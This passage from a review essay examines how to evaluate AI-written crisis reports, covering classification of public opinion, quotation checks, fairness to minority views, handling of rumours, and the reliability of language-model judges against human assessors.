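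Comparing several models' readings could expose some of these mistakes. *When Models Disagree* (2026) does this with 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about what shops must stock to join a food assistance programme. It uses disagreements between models to examine how they interpret the comments, rather than choosing the most accurate model. In a crisis, people could read only the posts the models disagree on, but they would miss any mistake that all the models made.

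Another option is to write the answer key before grading any reports. *What Are They Talking About?* (2025) does this for summaries of discussions, with a list of single opinions that works like a list of nuggets. Every report on an event would then be checked against the same list, which people could correct. But the discussions in that benchmark average only about four remarks each, so writing a list for 401 posts would take much more work.

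### Sorting the public from institutions

In OPOR-Bench, gpt-4o-mini classifies the author of each tweet as an ordinary user or an institution, based on the text alone. Its instructions associate informal language, personal opinions and eyewitness accounts with ordinary users, and formal or neutral language with institutions. It could therefore label a resident who calmly writes "The road to the hospital is closed" as an institution, or a fire service that jokes with its followers as an ordinary user.

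The model's score of 0.78 on this task is a macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for the two groups. A model can score about this well even when half the posts it labels as institutional come from the public. Suppose the public wrote 360 of 400 posts and institutions wrote 40, and a model classifies 90% of each group correctly. Its macro-F1 would be 0.79, but it would label 72 posts as institutional, and 36 of those would be from the public. A report could then present residents' accusations against the dam operator as the view of the authorities. Checking the account's name and profile would prevent many of these errors.

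### A stricter check on ten posts

A stricter check would classify the position each post takes, count how many posts take each position, compare the proportions with the report's wording, and look up each quotation. Suppose the flood collection contains these ten posts.

| Post | Author | Text | Who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resident A | "The dam operator opened the gates without warning anyone." | Operator |
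| 2 | Resident B | "The operator did this. My street is gone." | Operator |
| 3 | Resident B | "Still no apology from the operator for flooding us." | Operator |
| 4 | Resident C | "Great work by the dam operator. My kitchen is a lake." | Operator |
| 5 | Resident D | "It rained for three days. No dam could have coped." | Nobody, it was the rain |
| 6 | Resident E | "Let the investigators finish before blaming anyone." | Too early to say |
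| 7 | Resident F | "Is the school shelter still open?" | No view |
| 8 | Resident G | "The second dam has burst. Get out now." | No view |
| 9 | Water authority | "The cause of the flood is under investigation." | Too early to say |
| 10 | Newspaper | "Residents blame dam operator for flood" | No view of its own |

Whether "most residents blame the dam operator" is true depends on what the checker counts.

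| Unit | Number blaming the operator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Residents' posts | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Residents | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Residents' posts about blame | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Residents who posted about blame | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The claim that "most" residents accused the dam operator is right only if the checker leaves out the residents who wrote about something else. "Of the five residents who posted about blame, three accused the dam operator" would be better because anyone could check it.

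The result also depends on recognising that post 4 is sarcastic. If the checker took it as praise, it would count only two of the five residents as blaming the operator and wrongly reject "most". One such mistake would matter less among 400 posts, but a model that often misses sarcasm would keep erring in the same direction.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) provides some evidence of how well models classify positions. It used four models to label Reddit posts as for data centres, against them, or neither. The best model's agreement with two human reviewers averaged just over 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.786, so people also found some posts ambiguous.

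That study also shows that counting posts can give a very different picture from counting comments. Posts against data centres made up less than a third of the total but drew 43,946 comments, compared with 5,154 for posts in favour. Commenters don't necessarily agree with the post, though, so comments can't be counted as votes either.

Some systems already compare a summary's wording with its sources. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) instructs a model to check that words such as "only" and "most" match the scale in the source. *REFER* (2025) has one model estimate how common each opinion is, another compare the summary with those estimates, and a third correct the summary. Models are bad at counting across hundreds of posts, so it would be safer to have a model classify one post at a time and a program add up the results. The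 agency would also have to define its terms, for example by reserving "most" for more than half.

Even a perfect count describes only the people who posted. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, asked 11 policy researchers to try a system that summarises Reddit discussions, and some were sceptical because users of such platforms don't represent the wider population. One of the system's design goals is to present its results as the views of a particular community. By that standard, a crisis report should refer to "most of the posts about blame" rather than "most residents", unless it can cite a survey.

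### Checking quotations

Quotations are the easiest part of the focus section to check, because a program can search the posts for the exact words. The check is worthwhile because AI assistants can get quotes wrong. In a BBC test described by Nieman Lab, four assistants answered questions about the news, and 13% of the quotes they attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

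Models do not always invent quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) had a model pick out quotes from research data and traced all 21 in a sample back to the originals. It contrasts this with *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025), which it says implied that all the quotes in its test were fabricated. How often quotes are fabricated may therefore depend heavily on the model and how researchers use it.

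The search has to allow for edited quotes. In one example from *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, the model shortened a quote with an ellipsis, and the human researchers' published version also cut the quote and changed its punctuation. A program could ignore punctuation, search for the words on each side of an ellipsis and send any remaining mismatches to a person.

A quotation can match a post exactly and still misrepresent it. A report could quote post 4 as "Great work by the dam operator" and present it as support for the company. Comparing the report's description of each quotation with the position assigned to the original post would expose the error.

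### Whether models treat minority opinions fairly

One standard of fairness, used in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024), is that a summary should have the same balance of opinion as its sources. If 70% of the input comes from one side and 30% from the other, the summary should also be split 70 to 30, and an even split would be unfair.

But a summary can report how common each view is without dividing its space in the same proportions. "Most posts blame the operator, but a few blame the rain" gives each side one clause but still shows which view is more common. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and adds that a proportional summary may have to repeat itself when many people on one side say the same thing.

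Their alternative measures how likely the summary's sentences are to cover a document from each side. A summary counts as fair if the two probabilities are equal. The researchers chose 25 summaries of product reviews on which the two standards disagreed, and human ratings agreed with the new standard on 17 of them.

Li and colleagues then tested 13 models on five datasets, two of which contained groups of 20 or 30 tweets. All 13 gave too much weight to left-leaning tweets and to tweets that supported the person or policy under discussion. With news articles, the bias was generally in the opposite direction. The effect in tweets was small. For political leaning, the average difference in coverage was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for sentences picked at random. The models are now old, but the results show why a single summary can't reveal a small, consistent bias.

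*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on larger collections. The researchers gathered 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinions differed from those of most Americans. A small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

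Every model's summaries captured the self-declared minority's opinions less well than other people's. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and for these the average gap was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

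A gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale that the human raters used, so the effect was moderate at most. The gap may also be fair, because a short summary should give more space to common opinions than to rare ones. The two minority groups barely overlapped, and some people who thought their views were unusual had written much the same as everyone else. A summary that claimed a consensus when there was none would be a more serious failure.

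*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) addresses that failure with a system that works out what a group of film critics thinks before it writes the summary. A model records whether each critic liked the plot, the pacing and so on, and a formula finds the overall position that disagrees least with the individual reviews. A model then puts that position into words.

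GPT-5 and one other strong model could also produce reasonable summaries by combining opinions as they wrote, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse this way. Combining the opinions before writing gave steadier results. A crisis report could use the same approach for opinions about blame, but the system should keep the number of posts behind each position, because a single compromise position could hide a minority view.

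### Rating the plausibility of posts

The Opinion-Miner has no rule for false rumours, which is a problem if the second dam is intact and the warning in Post 8 is false. If the rumour spread widely, a report could get credit for including it as a core topic even if it didn't tell the reader the rumour was false.

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) proposes rating posts before writing the report. The system uses more than 200,000 tweets about six earthquakes. For each tweet, a model receives the text, time and location, and official estimates of the earthquake's impact in that area. It rates the tweet's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system then writes separate reports for different levels of plausibility and confidence, so an analyst can decide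 which to read first.

The official estimates are only a guide. A tweet about a collapsed building may be right even if the estimate for the area is low, because damage can be very local. Douglas and colleagues therefore want unusual reports kept so that someone can verify them. The method is less suited to arguments about blame, because there is no equivalent of an earthquake impact estimate for whether a dam operator acted negligently.

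A model may also judge information by the name attached to it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different named sources, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular sources, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. The preferences could also depend on how the source was named. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle.

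The effect on crisis reports is uncertain, because summarising hundreds of posts is a different task from choosing between two stories. Some preference for official sources is sensible when reporting whether a dam has burst, but it would distort an account of what residents think. Researchers could test for this preference by swapping the names on a set of posts and seeing whether the report changes. For the account of public opinion, they could also replace each name with a label saying only whether the author is a resident or an institution.

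### Repeat, label or drop a false post?

One reason to repeat the rumour is that the focus section is supposed to describe what people are saying. "Some residents say the second dam has burst" is faithful to the posts, and an official needs to know about the rumour if people are fleeing because of it. The model may also have no evidence that the rumour is false. But a hurried reader may remember the burst dam and forget "some residents say".

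Adding a label reduces that danger, but the label is itself a claim that needs support. If the water authority has posted that the second dam is intact, the report can state this and cite the post. If nothing in the collection confirms or refutes the rumour, the report should call it unconfirmed. Calling it false because it sounds unlikely would be a hallucination, and if the dam had burst, the mistake could lead to deaths.

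The case for dropping the rumour is that space is short, one person's post is not public opinion, and repeating it in an official report could make it seem more credible. But a model that drops whatever seems implausible could remove the first warning of a real disaster. It could also hide a belief that affects how people behave, such as the belief that cloud seeding caused the Texas floods.

Labelling is the best default for a rumour that many people are repeating. The event summary should leave it out or describe it as a rumour, and the focus section should give the number of posts that repeat it and any official response. The report can usually omit a false post that nobody has repeated, unless it concerns an immediate danger. In that case, the system should send the post straight to a person to verify, even if the report omits it.

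## Can a language model be trusted to score the reports?

A language model gives all of OPOR-Bench's scores, including those for public opinion. The evidence suggests that a well-chosen model judge can compare report-writing systems fairly well. It is less reliable for checking a single report or claim, which is the kind of check an official needs when deciding whether to act on a death toll.

### The case for model judges

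Scoring long reports by hand is slow. OPOR-Bench has 4,630 reports with 15 marks each. A careful reader who took 20 minutes per report would need about 1,500 hours to score them all, and each new model would add another 926 reports.

For the DRAGUN track, Zhang and colleagues built AutoJudge, which uses a language model to score reports against the human assessors' rubrics. According to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), AutoJudge assessed 780 reports and 77,880 pairs of questions in about 13 hours on one graphics card.

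Model judges can also reach the same conclusions as people, even when that means preferring human writing to machine writing. Liu and colleagues asked human raters and five recent models to compare human-written summaries with the models' own. Depending on the dataset and the model, people preferred the human summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and the model judges preferred them in 70% to 95%.

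### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers use several measures to compare a judge with human experts. Rank correlation measures how closely the two agree on the order of the reports, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Mean absolute error is the average difference between their scores, ignoring which is higher. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, measures how much more often they choose the same label than they would by chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

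A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. If experts give three reports scores of 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is perfect but the mean absolute error is one point.

### OPOR-Bench's test of its judges

Yu and colleagues had three experts practise on 50 reports to check that they understood the criteria the same way. Each expert then independently scored 500 other reports, covering 50 events, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the average of the published results for each group of marks. Agreement among the experts is measured by an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect.

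| Marks | Agreement among experts | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | DeepSeek-V3: correlation | DeepSeek-V3: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Summary (5 marks) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Timeline dates | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| Public opinion (4 marks) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| Suggestions (4 marks) | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

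Over all 15 marks, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts averaged about 0.70, and its marks differed from theirs by about half a point. DeepSeek-V3 did much worse, particularly on public opinion, where its marks were little better than random at identifying the reports the experts preferred. Both were leading models at the time, so a model's general ability doesn't guarantee that it will judge reports well.

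The average error alone can be misleading, as the results for suggestions show. GPT-4o's average error for suggestions is about the same as elsewhere, but its correlation with the experts' scores is only 0.43, and for feasibility it falls to 0.22. Nearly all the suggestions scored around 4, so a judge that gave every report a 4 would have had a small error without telling good advice from bad. The experts also agreed less with one another about suggestions, which lowers any judge's correlation with them.

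The three experts designed the scoring criteria themselves, so their marks are a good test of whether GPT-4o applies the criteria as intended, but not of whether the criteria measure what officials need. For example, GPT-4o and the experts could agree perfectly on giving a 1 both to a summary that omits the cause and to one that invents it, and officials still couldn't tell from the scores which summary contained the false accusation.

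The test also compares scores for individual reports, but the benchmark is mainly meant to rank models. Yu and colleagues could check the ranking directly, because their experts scored 100 reports by each of the five models. If the experts' average scores put the models in the same order as GPT-4o's, that would be better evidence for the ranking than a correlation of 0.70.

### Strict and lenient judges

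Some judge models also score more generously than others. Yu and colleagues found that the same reports averaged 4.02 when DeepSeek-V3 scored them and 3.62 when GPT-4o did. That gap of 0.40 is about twice the difference between the best and worst models in the benchmark. If one research team scored a poor model with DeepSeek-V3 and another scored a good model with GPT-4o, the poor model could easily get the higher score.

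Subtracting 0.40 from all of DeepSeek-V3's marks would not solve the problem, because the gap varies between parts of the report. Averaged over both writing methods, the gap is 0.02 for titles but 0.66 for timelines.

Despite these differences, the two judges rank the five models in the same order. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of reports, but a consistent bias would remain. If both judges scored longer and more detailed reports higher, for example, they could agree on a ranking that rewarded detail more than accuracy.

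### Do judges favour their own reports?

A model might also give higher marks to its own writing. Yu and colleagues found a difference of +0.03 points for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.02 for GPT-4o, and concluded that self-preference was negligible.

The published averages suggest that the study compared each judge's scores for its own reports with its scores for the other models' reports. That comparison doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own reports from real differences in quality. A judge that wrote worse reports than the others could inflate its own scores and still appear unbiased.

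Comparing the two judges gives a better estimate of self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports 0.06 points higher than GPT-4o's reports, and GPT-4o also scored DeepSeek-V3's reports higher, by 0.02 points. If neither judge favoured its own reports, the two gaps should be about the same. They differ by only 0.04, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion seems right for these two models.

It may not hold for others. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that models inflate the scores of text resembling their own. To limit this, they excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries and averaged those of the other four. For some models and some qualities, adding the model's own verdicts back changed whether the human or the model summaries scored higher. Excluding these verdicts is simple, but as they acknowledge, it can't remove a bias that all the judges share because of similar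 training.

### Errors that the judge would make itself

A more serious objection is that a judge may miss the kinds of error it would make itself. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that evaluators may be "blind" to such errors. For example, GPT-4o could misread a sarcastic post about the dam operator both when writing a report and when scoring one.

A test for self-preference would not detect this, because the judge would overlook the error in every model's reports. Comparing the judge with human experts can detect it if the experts notice the error.

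The results for dates are mildly encouraging. GPT-4o's reports did very badly on the dates of the timeline's phases, but the scores it gave for dates correlated well with the experts' scores. A judge that is given the correct dates only has to compare them with the report, which is easier than finding them.

The judge, GPT-4o, has no answer key for public opinion. Its scores there were also close to the experts', but the 50 events have about 20,000 posts in total. An expert who skimmed the posts could have missed the same sarcasm as GPT-4o, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the scores are correct.

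### Similarity scores and general quality ratings

Automatic measures that take less computation are not an obvious alternative. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that a report and a reference text share in the same order, ignoring any words in between. "The dam operator caused the flood" and "The dam operator did not cause the flood" share five words in the same order, so they score 0.71 out of 1 even though they contradict each other. BERTScore instead uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context.

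Kumar tested both, along with a general judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on model-written reports about Cyclone Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria. The general judge rated each report's usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility from 1 to 10. Kumar then compared all three scores with the reports' completeness, meaning their coverage of the 15 types of information.

ROUGE-L had no significant relationship with completeness for any of the disasters. BERTScore was clearly negatively correlated with it (between −0.43 and −0.47), so more complete reports tended to score lower. The general judge's correlation with completeness was 0.25 for Idai but negative for Irma and Maria, and none of these three correlations was significant after Kumar corrected for running several tests. A team that chose this judge because it seemed to work on Idai would have found that the positive correlation did not hold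 for the other two disasters.

Length explains part of BERTScore's result. On Idai, longer reports were more complete but had lower BERTScores. After Kumar controlled for length, the correlation weakened from −0.43 to −0.25, which suggests that length was not the only reason.

This matters for the LT4CPR competition because BERTScore makes up half of its main ranking. However, Kumar did not test BLEURT, which makes up the other half, or use the competition's own reference reports. Completeness is also a limited standard, because a model judge scores it and a report can cover every topic but get the figures wrong. The results show that these measures can't replace a check of what a report covers, but not which measure best detects false claims.

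### Four judges against one person

Kumar also checked the judges that scored completeness. For each of 100 items, Kumar labelled one type of information as absent, partly present or present in one report on Idai, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Half the items came from professional reports and half from reports written by models.

| Judge | Items with a verdict | Same label as Kumar | Kappa |
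|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 91.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 85.6% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 82.8% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 79.0% | 0.59 |

The raw percentages are flattering because Kumar labelled 72 of the items "present". A judge that gave that answer every time would have been right 72% of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

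Kumar and Gemini would have agreed on about 55% of items by chance, given how often each of them used each label. Gemini's kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.80. The judge that always answers "present" would have a kappa of 0.

A judge with a good average can also do poorly on one kind of report. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on the professional reports but only 0.47 on the machine-written ones, the kind it would score in a benchmark. Gemini's fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73.

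Missing verdicts can also distort the results. On the full set of Idai reports, Qwen failed to give a usable verdict 159 times, many of them about the report's date and issuing organisation. For that type of information, it gave no usable verdict on 28 of 56 professional reports but only 3 of 102 machine-written ones. The completeness score leaves out these failures, so it could favour one group of reports over the other.

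The check covered only one disaster and involved only one person, who had also approved the 15 categories. Practitioners might disagree with Kumar's labels, just as the human labels in faithfulness benchmarks are sometimes wrong.

### The dispute over replacing human assessors

Search engine researchers have argued about model judges for longer. Their tests traditionally rely on people to decide which documents are relevant to a request.

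*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), by Faggioli and colleagues, set out the main objections early. One is that "LLMs are not people", so their judgements may differ systematically from those of real users. Another is that the evaluation could be circular, since a search system could use the same model that judges it. One possible reply, also given in the paper, is that the judging model might be too expensive to run inside a search system.

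Some studies support using language models as assessors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) recounts that Thomas and colleagues found that models labelled documents about as well as TREC's assessors and much better than crowd workers. Upadhyay and colleagues then built UMBRELA, an open tool for such labelling, and later work with it produced system rankings very similar to those based on human labels.

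On the other side, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) and *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) take the positions stated in their titles.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Search researchers usually compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order:

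**tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs**

AutoJudge achieved a tau of 0.87 when it scored DRAGUN's reports, which means that the two rankings agree on about 94% of pairs if there are no ties. But ranking the systems was easier than it sounds, because five of them mostly failed to write a report. Placing those five below the others is enough to get nearly a third of the pairs right.

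Judging individual documents is a harder test. The Brazilian Portuguese study reviews work in which model and human labels could differ on particular documents even when they produced similar rankings. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, human assessors still judged relevance that year, although a new task asked automatic systems to do the same. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that models and people often marked different passages of a relevant document as useful. It concludes that models can greatly reduce the work but "cannot replace humans as assessors".

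Even rankings based on model labels can differ from human rankings. The Brazilian Portuguese study describes earlier tests in which the two matched on some measures of search quality but differed on others, including the share of the top ten results that are relevant.

Circularity is the more serious threat. *Insider Knowledge* reports that UMBRELA's rankings had a tau of 0.89 with human rankings for ordinary search systems, but only 0.63 once the systems contained parts of the judge. Among the top ten systems, tau was 0.38, meaning that the two rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

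The earlier reply about cost is now weak, because some systems already have evaluation methods built in. The borrowed methods can bring real improvements, and human assessors confirmed some in the UMBRELA experiment. But the judge then measures the size of the improvements poorly, and it is least reliable among the leading systems, where researchers need it most.

Models can therefore do much of the marking, as their supporters argue, but they should not set the standard on their own, as their opponents warn. The two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Soboroff also co-wrote a large study of UMBRELA with Upadhyay, and Clarke helped to build AutoJudge, which relies on rubrics that people wrote.

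### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to have people decide which facts matter and use the model only to match statements to those facts, as Dietz proposes in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). People should write their list of facts before seeing a model's suggestions, because the suggestions can influence what they consider important. For a crisis report, ordinary software can do more of the marking by checking dates, death tolls and quotations.

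Researchers should then test the judge on machine-written reports of the kind it will score, comparing its marks with those of people who did not design the criteria. They should publish the results separately for each type of mark, along with the number of missing verdicts. Otherwise, a good average could hide that the judge scores titles well but can't assess public opinion.

The test should also measure how often the judge passes claims that are wrong. *The RAT* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini recognised most correct answers but also accepted many incorrect ones, so it overestimated how well systems performed. If researchers know both rates, they can correct the average:

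**true share supported = (share passed − false pass rate) ÷ (correct pass rate − false pass rate)**

Suppose a judge passes 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. A system whose claims are 80% supported would score 82%, and one whose claims are 60% supported would score 69%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the systems shrinks from 20 points to 13. The formula recovers the true figures only if the judge has the same error rates for both systems. GPT-5.6 Luna's uneven results show that this isn't a safe assumption, so people should label a sample from each system.

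Using several judges from different companies, and excluding each model's verdicts on its own reports, would reduce self-preference. Researchers should name the judge and avoid comparing scores from different judges. They should also keep some of the fact lists, prompts or judge models secret until the systems have submitted their reports. This makes the results harder to reproduce at first, but they can publish everything afterwards and use new events for the next round.

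A judge's verdict on a single report is still not safe to act on. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of Kumar's four judges, disagreed with the human label on 9 of 100 items. Before a report reaches an official, a person should check any death toll or accusation against the source documents.
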